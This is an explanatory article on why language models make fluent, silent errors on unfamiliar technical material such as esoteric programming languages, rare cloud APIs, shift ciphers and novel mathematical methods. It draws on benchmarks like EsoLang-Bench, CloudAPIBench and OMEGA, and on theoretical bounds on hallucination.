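# Out-of-distribution failures of frontier language models in unfamiliar technical fields

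## What counts as an unfamiliar technical field

An out-of-distribution failure is an error that a machine-learning model makes on material unlike its training data. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write good Python and do well on standard exam questions. But the same models may give wrong answers when a task involves a rare programming language, a little-studied part of cryptography or the settings of low-level system software. These errors are easy to overlook because the wrong answers read as smoothly as correct ones. How often they occur depends heavily on the model, how recent it is and the tools it is used with.

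A task is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model when it differs from the training material in its surface form, the facts it needs or the method it calls for. This definition is hard to apply because hardly anyone outside the developing company can inspect the training material.

### From raw text to assistant

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. It is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, developers run a huge, varied collection of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This produces a base model, which post-training refines, partly with worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad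 ones (reinforcement learning). In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check. Tasks whose answers a program can check are called verifiable tasks, and developers can train on them without a human judge.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Before post-training, they were trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. A subject with little coverage in the first stage can therefore get much more later.

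### Out of which distribution?

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution p(x, y), where x is an input, such as a question, and y is the correct output. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "shift" to mean a difference between the training and test distributions. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), either factor can differ. In covariate shift, only p(x) changes, so the questions are new but the correct answer to any given question stays the same. In label shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct output. The survey's example is "it doesn't run", which is a criticism of software but praise for mascara. In full shift, both factors change.

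The survey also has a category called "assumed shift", for studies that assume, without checking, that the training and test data differ, often because the researchers can't access the training data. This category fits most later work on frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

Access to information about training data has not improved. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by other models). Anthropic's more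 detailed *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillions tokens", the top band on the form. It doesn't break this down by subject, so readers can't tell how much of the text concerned, say, elliptic curves.

Researchers who want to be certain that an input is OOD have to work with models other than frontier models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then adds typos, which are OOD for that model almost by construction. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes the Olmo and Apertus models because their training data are public, but none of the models it studies has more than 12 billion parameters. Such models give researchers more control, but they are far weaker than the ones people worry about.

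A question can also be familiar while the situation around it is new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that for language models the relevant distribution includes the goals, the interaction protocol and the scoring rule. On this view, a model may look robust because a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) resembles its pretraining data, but fail when the tool interface or a hidden assumption changes.

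### Stand-ins for the missing data

Researchers estimate data scarcity for the large commercial models from public evidence, most often a count of code repositories. Data scarcity here means how little of a subject is likely to be in the training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a test built on esoteric programming languages (languages invented as puzzles or jokes), reports counts of topic tags on the code-sharing site GitHub from May 2026. Python had 684,596 tagged repositories, about 340 times as many as Brainfuck (2,028) and more than 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare (11).

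Differences that large would probably remain after any reasonable correction, but the counts are rough. Sharma and Chopra assume that tags undercount every language uniformly. This is perhaps a shaky assumption, since the owner of a Brainfuck project has more reason to tag it than the owner of a Python script. A repository with the Brainfuck tag may also hold an interpreter written in another language and very little Brainfuck. The count leaves out textbooks and manuals, as well as the licensed datasets, consenting users' coding sessions and synthetic text that Anthropic lists among its sources. Ettinger and colleagues also note that a training mix may repeat some of its material, and this weighting can't be determined from a public count.

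A problem should also be new to a model if it was first published after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. This evidence soon goes out of date as newer models are released. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Fable 5 has data up to January 2026, while the cutoff for Fable 5.1 is June 2026, so a test from March 2026 should be new to Fable 5 but may have been in Fable 5.1's training data. Cutoff dates are also imprecise. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5, yet Anthropic's summary for that model mentions data collected up to July. A newly published problem may also be an old exercise with the numbers changed.

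Testing with unpublished problems avoids relying on publication dates. An expert writes the problems, keeps them private and reports only scores. Outsiders therefore cannot check the questions or the answer key, and a problem with unpublished wording may still be solvable by a textbook method. Each test run also makes the problems less secret, because it sends them to the company that operates the model. Sharma and Chopra plan to replenish their private set with at least 40 new problems every six months.

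Sharma and Chopra also argue that developers have no commercial reason to teach models Brainfuck, because training costs money and nobody deploys products in the language. This is plausible before a benchmark exists. Afterwards, developers have a reason to train on the language because a good score is valuable, and they can easily generate synthetic practice problems for any language that has an interpreter. Sharma and Chopra concede that their protection against leaks weakens over time.

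### Form, facts and method

Suppose a variant of Python numbers list items from one instead of zero. Item 1 of the list a, b is then "a", but a model answering from habit would say "b". The task and the reasoning are ordinary, and only the surface form has changed. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models available at the time on familiar tasks and on versions with one default assumption changed. Models that did better on the familiar version mostly did better on the altered one too, which suggests some transferable reasoning, but they still scored lower on the altered versions. On one spatial task, GPT-4 had the highest score under the usual conditions and also the largest drop.

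A field can also be unfamiliar because the model lacks facts it cannot derive. To switch on the serial port of an obscure microcontroller, for example, a program must write to a particular memory address. The manufacturer chose that address, so a model cannot work it out by reasoning. A model that was not trained on the datasheet can only guess, and a plausible guess has the same format as the true address. If the datasheet exists, the simple remedy is to include it in the prompt.

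Documentation helps a model less when the method it needs is new to it. Consider a toy random-number generator that turns a state x into the remainder of 5x + 3 after division by 16. To find the state that came before 2, one can run all 16 possible states forward and see which gives 2. One can also run the rule backwards by subtracting 3, multiplying by 13, and again keeping the remainder after division by 16. Multiplying by 13 undoes multiplication by 5 here because 5 × 13 = 65, which leaves remainder 1. The result is 3, which checks out because 5 × 3 + 3 = 18 leaves remainder 2. With 2 to the power 128 states, the forward search is infeasible, but the backward method still takes one subtraction and one multiplication (by a different constant). A model whose training covered only forward search would have to come up with the backward method itself, because the generator's documentation would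 not describe it.

*OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, separates three degrees of unfamiliarity. Exploratory problems extend a known skill to a larger case, such as from an octagon to a dodecagon. Compositional problems combine two known skills. Transformative problems require a different approach, such as working in reverse instead of enumerating cases. Real technical tasks often involve form, facts and method at once, so a failure alone seldom shows which the model lacked.

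### Silent errors and the counting of successes

Some wrong answers fail visibly. A compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, rejects code that breaks the grammar of the language, and other code compiles but then crashes. Sharma and Chopra separate both cases from logic errors, where the program runs without crashing but prints the wrong thing. A logic error is a silent error, which is a well-formed answer that runs or reads normally but is wrong. The "b" from the altered Python is a silent error, and so is a valid configuration file that opens the wrong network port.

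Appearance is a poor guide to silent errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) compared generated programs with reference solutions by a standard measure of textual similarity, and programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than programs that behaved identically. It therefore ran the code against tests, and it popularised a way of counting successes, pass@k: the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. Testers generate n attempts, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones and compute

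pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no correct attempt, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one.

With n = 8 attempts, of which c = 1 is correct, the formula gives 1 − C(7, 1)/C(8, 1) = 1 − 7/8 = 0.125 for k = 1. For k = 8 it gives 1 − C(7, 8)/C(8, 8) = 1 − 0/1 = 1, because there are only seven failures to choose from. The same eight attempts thus yield 12.5% or 100%, depending on k. The k = 8 estimate is also coarse. If the true chance of success per attempt is one in eight, the estimate is 1 for about 66% of batches of eight and 0 for the rest, which is right on average but gives little information about a single problem.

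A high pass@8 helps a user only if there is a way to identify a correct attempt. Running tests makes this easy. If no test exists and the other seven answers are wrong with no visible sign of error, the user can't tell which of the eight confidently stated answers is correct.

### What "scale" can mean

People often ask whether bigger models will make these failures disappear, and "bigger" can mean several things. The oldest meaning is more parameters, along with more training data and computation. It can also mean more post-training or more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering. Inference compute grows when a model writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning or makes many attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, and less from model size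 alone.

Parameter count can be a poor guide to a model's performance. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the older OLMo 2 Instruct scored 0.9% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1%. Both have 32 billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference. Training data, post-training and reasoning length all changed between them, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

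Tools can improve a model's performance without any change to its weights. A harness is the software that gives a model files, commands, feedback and a limited number of attempts. A model in a harness that acts in repeated steps and sees the results is an agent. An agent can compile its program, read the error message and try again. It can fix many errors this way, but it can fix those that produce no message only where it has a test to run. To judge a claim that a model "cannot write" a programming language, one must know whether the model had access to an interpreter.

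### Two confounds

Models may do worse on scarce subjects simply because those subjects are harder. Brainfuck is rare, but it also has only eight commands and no named variables, and people find it painful to use too. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone should not bring scores close to zero, since models have solved Olympiad problems and even open research problems. But models solved those problems in familiar notation, so their success does not show that Brainfuck would be easy if it were common. Sharma and Chopra grant that settling the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as one that varies how much training exposure models get to an invented language of matched complexity.

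The other confound is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which spurious rewards raised a model's benchmark score as effectively as correct ones, because earlier training data had included the test. Contamination can hide a weakness in a rare subject, or inflate the baseline in a common one, which makes the drop to the rare subject look steeper than it is. Because of contamination and difficulty, the size of a gap between common and rare material does not by itself measure the effect of scarcity.

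### The strongest models in December 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 and based on evidence from before December 2025, listed problems that need novel mathematical insight and independent multi-day projects among the things that AI could not do. As of December 2026, the first limitation is obsolete because AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The second is becoming outdated, as the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, Anthropic reported that some of Fable 5.1's largest gains over its predecessor were in scientific and engineering work at the command line, which is close to the fields this report covers. Cryptography's status as an unfamiliar field also changed within the year. A failure from 2023, or even from early 2026, is evidence about the models and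 harnesses of that date, and only a rerun can show whether it persists.

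## Why rare material produces fluent errors

An answer about a rare subject usually has a common form, such as a date. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Dates are common in web text, so the model could easily produce one, but Kalai's birthday was probably rare or missing in its training data. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such errors, which differ on whether a larger model would make fewer of them.

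### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the number of training documents that contain it. They mainly used models with public training data, such as BLOOM, a multilingual family with up to 176 billion parameters. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The count is rough, since the researchers read a sample of 300 such documents and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

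The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data held around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held around ten thousand. Kandpal and colleagues ran two checks on whether rare questions are simply harder. In the first, human raters did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but this is weak evidence about recall because they had the background text in front of them. In the second, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then retrained it from scratch after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where the documents had been plentiful but barely changed where they had been scarce, because the original model had done badly there too. This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, although the researchers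 only removed documents and never added any for a rare fact.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" also estimates how large a model would have to be to know rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, each tenfold increase in BLOOM's parameter count added about the same number of percentage points to its accuracy. Extending that trend, the paper estimates that matching humans or a strong specialised system would take more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times BLOOM's size, though its introduction gives 10^15. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the trend and assume that nothing except size changes.

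The largest models of 2022 trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas the Olmo 3 models of 2025 trained on trillions. Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more text would help much, partly because public collections resemble each other. They counted the relevant documents for each question in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora, so a fact that is rare in one collection tends to be rare in the others. But a developer who seeks out manuals for a neglected subject is adding a different kind of text, so the extrapolation is best read as a forecast for one training recipe.

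Supplying the relevant fact worked much better than using a bigger model. When the researchers put the right Wikipedia paragraph into the prompt, accuracy rose most on questions about the rarest facts. Ordinary keyword search also helped, though it sometimes missed the right paragraph.

### Rare interfaces

Programmers depend on many small facts about other people's software. An application programming interface (API) is the set of named functions a service offers to other programs, and a call with the wrong name or arguments fails. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks, in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. Each task stops just before a call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service, and the model has to write the call. A program then checks whether the call matches the function's documented name and the arguments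 it accepts.

Jain and colleagues counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote valid calls for 94% of frequent functions (more than 100 occurrences) and 39% of infrequent ones (ten or fewer). To limit the effect of difficulty, they picked functions with a range of argument counts in each group. Because GPT-4o's training data is private, the counts are only a proxy for how often each function appeared in it.

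They then gave a small model, StarCoder2-3B, documentation from a search tool that always found the right page. A list of the function's arguments added about 53 tokens and raised the share of valid calls from 42% to 87% across all tasks. The function's name alone raised it only to 53%, so much of what the model lacked was knowledge of the exact arguments.

Real search tools make mistakes, so Jain and colleagues also set theirs to return the right page only half the time. The table gives the percentage of valid calls with no documentation, with documentation for every task, and with documentation only when the model seemed to need it.

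| Model | Frequent functions: none / always / when needed | Infrequent functions: none / always / when needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 / 55 / 94 | 39 / 48 / 55 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90 / 69 / 87 | 35 / 51 / 55 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 89 / 70 / 89 | 25 / 49 / 46 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 88 / 62 / 88 | 12 / 46 / 43 |

Always supplying documentation helped every model with infrequent functions and hurt every model with frequent ones. The harm was greatest for GPT-4o, because a wrong page often led it to replace a call it would otherwise have written correctly. The "when needed" rule had the model draft a call first, then fetched documentation if the drafted name did not exist or if the model gave any part of the name a probability below 0.8. Under this rule, GPT-4o consulted documentation for 3% of frequent functions and 51% of infrequent ones. The model's probabilities thus carried some information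 about gaps in its knowledge, even though the drafted call showed no sign of them.

In 53% of its invalid calls to infrequent functions, GPT-4o named a function that does not exist. CodeGemma-7B made the same kind of error when it wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details` instead of `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The invented name is arguably more natural, but Python would raise an error as soon as the line ran. Another 13% of GPT-4o's invalid calls used a real function that did the wrong job. These errors are more likely to go unnoticed, because a program that calls `get_application_health` instead of `get_deployed_application_health` may run normally and report on the wrong thing. These figures describe mid-2024 models that wrote a single call and could not run it to read the error message.

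### Facts that the training data never contained

Both of those studies are about material that a model may have seen a few times. Kalai and colleagues instead derive a minimum error rate from the facts that a model has never seen, and they estimate how many such facts there are by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each concern a person who appears only once. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of statements whose subject occurs exactly once, here 20%. Alan Turing showed that this share estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. If we remove one of the ten statements at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its subject will be missing from the other nine only if it was one of the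 two singletons, which has a 20% chance of happening.

If a very large corpus has a singleton rate of 20%, about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will concern people whom the corpus never mentions. If birthdays follow no pattern, the corpus gives no clue to their birthdays, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365. A model that always guesses will therefore be wrong on about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all the questions.

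The proof also has to cover models that sometimes decline to answer, so Kalai and colleagues use a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. They mix true statements and random false ones in equal parts, then use the language model as a classifier. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. They prove that a model's error rate when generating is at least twice this classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms. If the model spreads its guesses evenly over the year for each unknown person, every date gets a probability of 1/365, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true ones. True statements make up half the mixture, and 20% of them are about unknown people, so the classifier's error rate is 10%. Doubling it gives 20% again.

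With the corrections included, the theorem for N training statements about birthdays reads

error rate ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with at least 99% probability. For a billion statements the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, which leaves a minimum of 18.9% − δ. For ten thousand statements the third term alone is 90 percentage points, so the formula gives a negative number and rules nothing out.

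The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training distribution that fall on responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. A model that said "I don't know" about every unknown person would make no errors, and all of its output would fall on such responses. Only 80% of the training distribution would, because people who write about the unknown 20% state the dates. δ would then be 0.20, and the minimum would correctly drop to about zero.

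The theorem is strong only for models with a small δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces such models, because a base model with a large δ could improve its training score with a simple rescaling of its probabilities. They don't think false answers are inevitable after post-training, but they argue that the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing, so models keep doing it.

The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Breaking these assumptions would tend to raise the error rate. The assumption that most limits the theorem in technical fields is that answers are arbitrary, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. The register addresses of an obscure chip are fairly close to arbitrary. Function names often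 follow conventions, so a model can guess some of them, and the solution to an equation isn't arbitrary at all.

An earlier theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) covers models that receive no prompts and cannot abstain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the theorem's bound gives no information once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it. A further assumption about the probabilities of statements fixes this.

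The 2025 paper gives little direct experimental support for the theorem. Besides the birthday question, it reports a test in which ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama all gave the wrong title and year for Kalai's dissertation. The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues comes closer to a controlled test, since deleting the documents turned known facts into unknown ones and accuracy fell. But it scored only whether answers were right, so it did not separate false answers from abstentions, as the theorem does.

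### Probable outputs

A model can also go wrong when the prompt contains everything it needs. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that training a model to predict each word from the words before it (autoregression) biases it towards probable text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. The paper's main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common in online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers.

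In one test, GPT-4 had to decode "V jvyy abg tvir hc rira sbe n zbahzrag", written in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. The correct answer is "I will not give up even for a monument", but GPT-4 wrote "I will not give up even for a moment". In the cipher, "moment" is "zbzrag", which is two letters shorter than the last word of the prompt.

Bayes' rule shows how the likelier sentence can win:

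P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well the ciphertext fits a candidate answer, and the second is how probable the answer is as English. For a model that had fully mastered the cipher, the fit would be 1 for "monument" and 0 for "moment", and the second factor would make no difference. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that the model's grasp is imperfect, the fits are 0.9 and 0.05, and "moment" is 100 times as probable as "monument" after "give up even for a". The scores are then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "monument" and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for "moment", so the wrong word scores higher. If the fits improve to 0.999 and 0.001, the scores become 0.999 and 0.1, and the right word scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

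The experiments mostly support them. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. How common the task was mattered even more. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar famously used, but only 2% on a shift of 2. Difficulty doesn't explain this gap, because a shift of 2 is not harder than both 1 and 3 by any sensible measure. The result for a shift of 13 fits less well. That shift was by far the most common in the web corpus the researchers checked, yet GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

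The errors on rare shifts were especially fluent. One message with a shift of 10 was about a doctor of humanities who founded a university and a newspaper, but GPT-4 returned the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. When a model can barely apply the rule, how well each candidate answer fits the input has little effect on its choice, so it outputs the most probable English, which can read better than the correct answer.

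A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason through many intermediate steps before answering. Most of the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had closed. o1-preview scored 100% at building acronyms from the first letters of words, which is a common task, and 99.9% at building them from the second letters, which is rare. GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. The gap reopened on harder versions of the tasks, for instance when the model had to sort words that all began with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order. The bias toward probable sentences had shrunk less. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

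That model dates from September 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about the reasoning models of 2026. McCoy and colleagues suggested that a model could avoid the problem by running Python code. A program that undoes a shift of 12 is as short as one that undoes a shift of 13, and it returns "monument" even when the sentence is odd.

### Unfamiliar methods

None of this explains what happens when a model has the facts and the basic skills but must combine them in a new way. *OMEGA* tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning on about a thousand generated mathematics problems at a time. It then tested the model on problems that differed from the training set in a known way.

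On exploratory problems, which are larger cases of the same kind, practice carried over quite well in some subjects. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty the model had practised and by 53 points at higher difficulty. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. Even within the narrow skill of finding greatest common divisors, practice on levels 1 to 4 did not improve performance on level 5, where the model still solved only 3% of problems.

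The gains were mostly small on compositional problems. Training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not improve performance on problems that required both.

In the transformative test, one practice problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which is naturally solved by working through the cases. The matching test problem asks how many words of length n can be made from the letters a, b and c when there are n − 1 copies of each. Here it is much quicker to count all 3^n strings and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3^n − 3. Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting, about the rank of matrices, practice lowered the model's accuracy from 70% to 40%. The researchers suggest that training can entrench a familiar tactic.

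This is clear evidence about a small model with a short course of training, but it can't be extended to frontier models, which *OMEGA* tested only on problems of increasing size. Four reasoning models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, fell from near-perfect accuracy to near zero as the problems grew. On one counting puzzle, dozens of attempts at the hardest level produced no correct answer, even though a standard algorithm needs to track only 36 intermediate states. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers about the rank of a matrix, the share of reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% on the easiest problems to under 40% on the hardest. Guesses about the answer took up more of the reasoning, while the arithmetic stayed accurate. AI systems have since solved open problems, so language models can find new methods in at least some cases.

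Changing only the numbers in a problem can make a model answer wrongly, even when the method stays the same. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They used four pairs of numbers and asked GPT-4 each version 60 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had one brother and four sisters.

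The models could do the parts of the task, and they handled control questions such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer. Taking the most common answer over many attempts didn't fix the errors, because the most common answer was wrong on the versions the models did badly on. The wrong answers often came with a confident and plausible explanation.

The journal version, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did clearly better, but their performance still fluctuated strongly. These models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The result is hard to explain by the rarity of the subject alone, since neither families nor small numbers are rare. Some versions of the problem may resemble riddles in the training data more than others do, but the experiment doesn't test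 this.

### Which accounts predict improvement with size

The singleton bound predicts no improvement from adding parameters. The formula has no term for their number, because no model can recover an arbitrary fact from data that does not contain it. Collecting more data can help, as can looking the fact up or learning to abstain.

The work on rare facts does predict slow improvement. This result is compatible with the singleton bound because Kandpal and colleagues left out questions with no relevant documents. A larger model can retain more of what it has seen once or twice. The bound is consistent with this because it uses facts seen once only to estimate how many were never seen.

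API calls show the same pattern as rare facts. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder wrote valid calls for 5% of infrequent functions, and the 33-billion-parameter version did so for 35%. On frequent functions they scored 79% and 90%, so the larger model's advantage was greater on infrequent functions. The trend was uneven in another family, StarCoder2, which scored 12%, 9% and 25% at 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

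For probable outputs, a larger model should do better if its size gives it a better grasp of the rule, which may not happen if it has seen few examples. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13, compared with 21% for the older GPT-3.5, but both decoded almost none with the 22 rare shifts. McCoy and colleagues had no pair of models that differed only in size, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

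The evidence on methods is weakest on the effect of model size. *OMEGA* ran its practice experiments only on 7-billion-parameter models. Nezhurina and colleagues found that small models almost never solved the Alice problem while the largest often did, but the largest were also the ones whose results varied widely between versions of the problem. Some failures that seem to result from a model being too small have turned out to depend on how it works through the problem. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably counted one.

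## Unfamiliar programming languages without tools

In Jain and colleagues' tests, adding documentation to the prompt fixed many of the failed cloud calls, because the models often lacked only a function's name or arguments. Learning a whole programming language from a prompt is harder. Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench, published in March 2026 and revised in May, gave models the documentation for a rare language along with each problem. The best model solved 9 of 80 problems in the language where it did best, while the strongest models solved all 80 in Python.

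### The benchmark

The problems are short exercises, 20 in each of four tiers. Examples include adding two integers (Easy), computing a factorial (Medium), counting the primes up to N (Hard), and finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list (Extra-Hard). Before running any model, one of the authors assigned the tiers by how complex each algorithm is in ordinary pseudocode. To solve a problem, a program must print exactly the right output on six hidden tests.

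Brainfuck has eight single-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs are written on a two-dimensional grid and can run across it in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and newlines. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions. Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the characters' adjectives set the values of variables.

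In earlier versions of the work, Python's lead over these languages was 1,000 to 100,000 times, while in the GitHub counts from May 2026 it was 340 to just over 60,000 times. In one conference abstract, Sharma and Chopra described the earlier range as a ratio of training data, not repositories.

The May revision names five models: GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, the older o4-mini-high, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. None could search the web or run code. In the zero-shot condition, a model saw the documentation and the problem, and in the few-shot condition it also saw three solved problems. In the other three conditions, the harness ran the program and returned the results for up to five rounds of revision. Under "self-scaffolding", the results went straight back to the model. The other two added a critic that commented on the failure, and one of these also added a planner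 that first wrote pseudocode. In these three conditions, the tests were hidden only at the first attempt, because the harness then sent back each test's input and expected output.

The table shows the most problems, out of 80, that any model solved in each language.

| Language | Zero-shot | Few-shot | With interpreter feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Brainfuck | 2 | 3 | 5 |
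| Shakespeare | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these solutions were to Easy problems. The 9 problems solved in Befunge-98 are the 11.2% that Sharma and Chopra report as their best result. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one per language. Interpreter feedback helped somewhat, but adding a critic brought no detectable further gain (p = 0.803), perhaps because the critic was no better at the language than the model it critiqued.

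Sharma and Chopra also made eight attempts at each problem with more randomness in the sampling. In three of the five languages, pass@8 was zero for every model. Oddly, with a single zero-shot attempt, all models scored zero only in Whitespace and Unlambda. In at least one language, then, some model did worse with eight attempts than with one.

It is also unclear which models produced the main scores. The March version attributes them to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, while the May revision names GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The three models have 24 scores across four prompting strategies in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and 22 of these are the same in both versions, including all eight for the GPT model. The few-shot versus zero-shot comparison also gives p = 0.505 in both versions, even though the sampling settings differ too. New runs of different models would rarely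 match this closely. The scores probably describe frontier models of late 2025 or early 2026, but they can't be used to judge whether GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.2.

### A Brainfuck program that fails silently

The Brainfuck program `,>,<[->+<]>.` reads two bytes and prints their sum. A comma reads a byte into the current memory cell, and a full stop prints the current cell. `<` and `>` move one cell left or right, and `+` and `-` increase or decrease the current cell by one. The commands between square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. With inputs 2 and 3, the memory changes as follows.

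| Commands | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Current cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` reads 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| `>,` reads 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| `<` | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| `[->+<]`, first pass | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| `[->+<]`, second pass | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| `>` | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| `.` prints 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Without the last `>`, the program would print 0 for every pair of inputs, because it would still be on cell 0, and the loop only ends when that cell is 0. The interpreter would report no error, and someone who doesn't know Brainfuck would have trouble spotting the missing character.

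Even the correct version would fail the benchmark's "Sum Two Integers" problem, where the input is text. The text "5 7" arrives as the bytes 53, 32 and 55, the character codes for 5, space and 7. The program would add the first two and print byte 85, the letter U. In a worked example from Sharma and Chopra, a model's first attempt also confuses character codes with numbers.

### Syntax errors and logic errors

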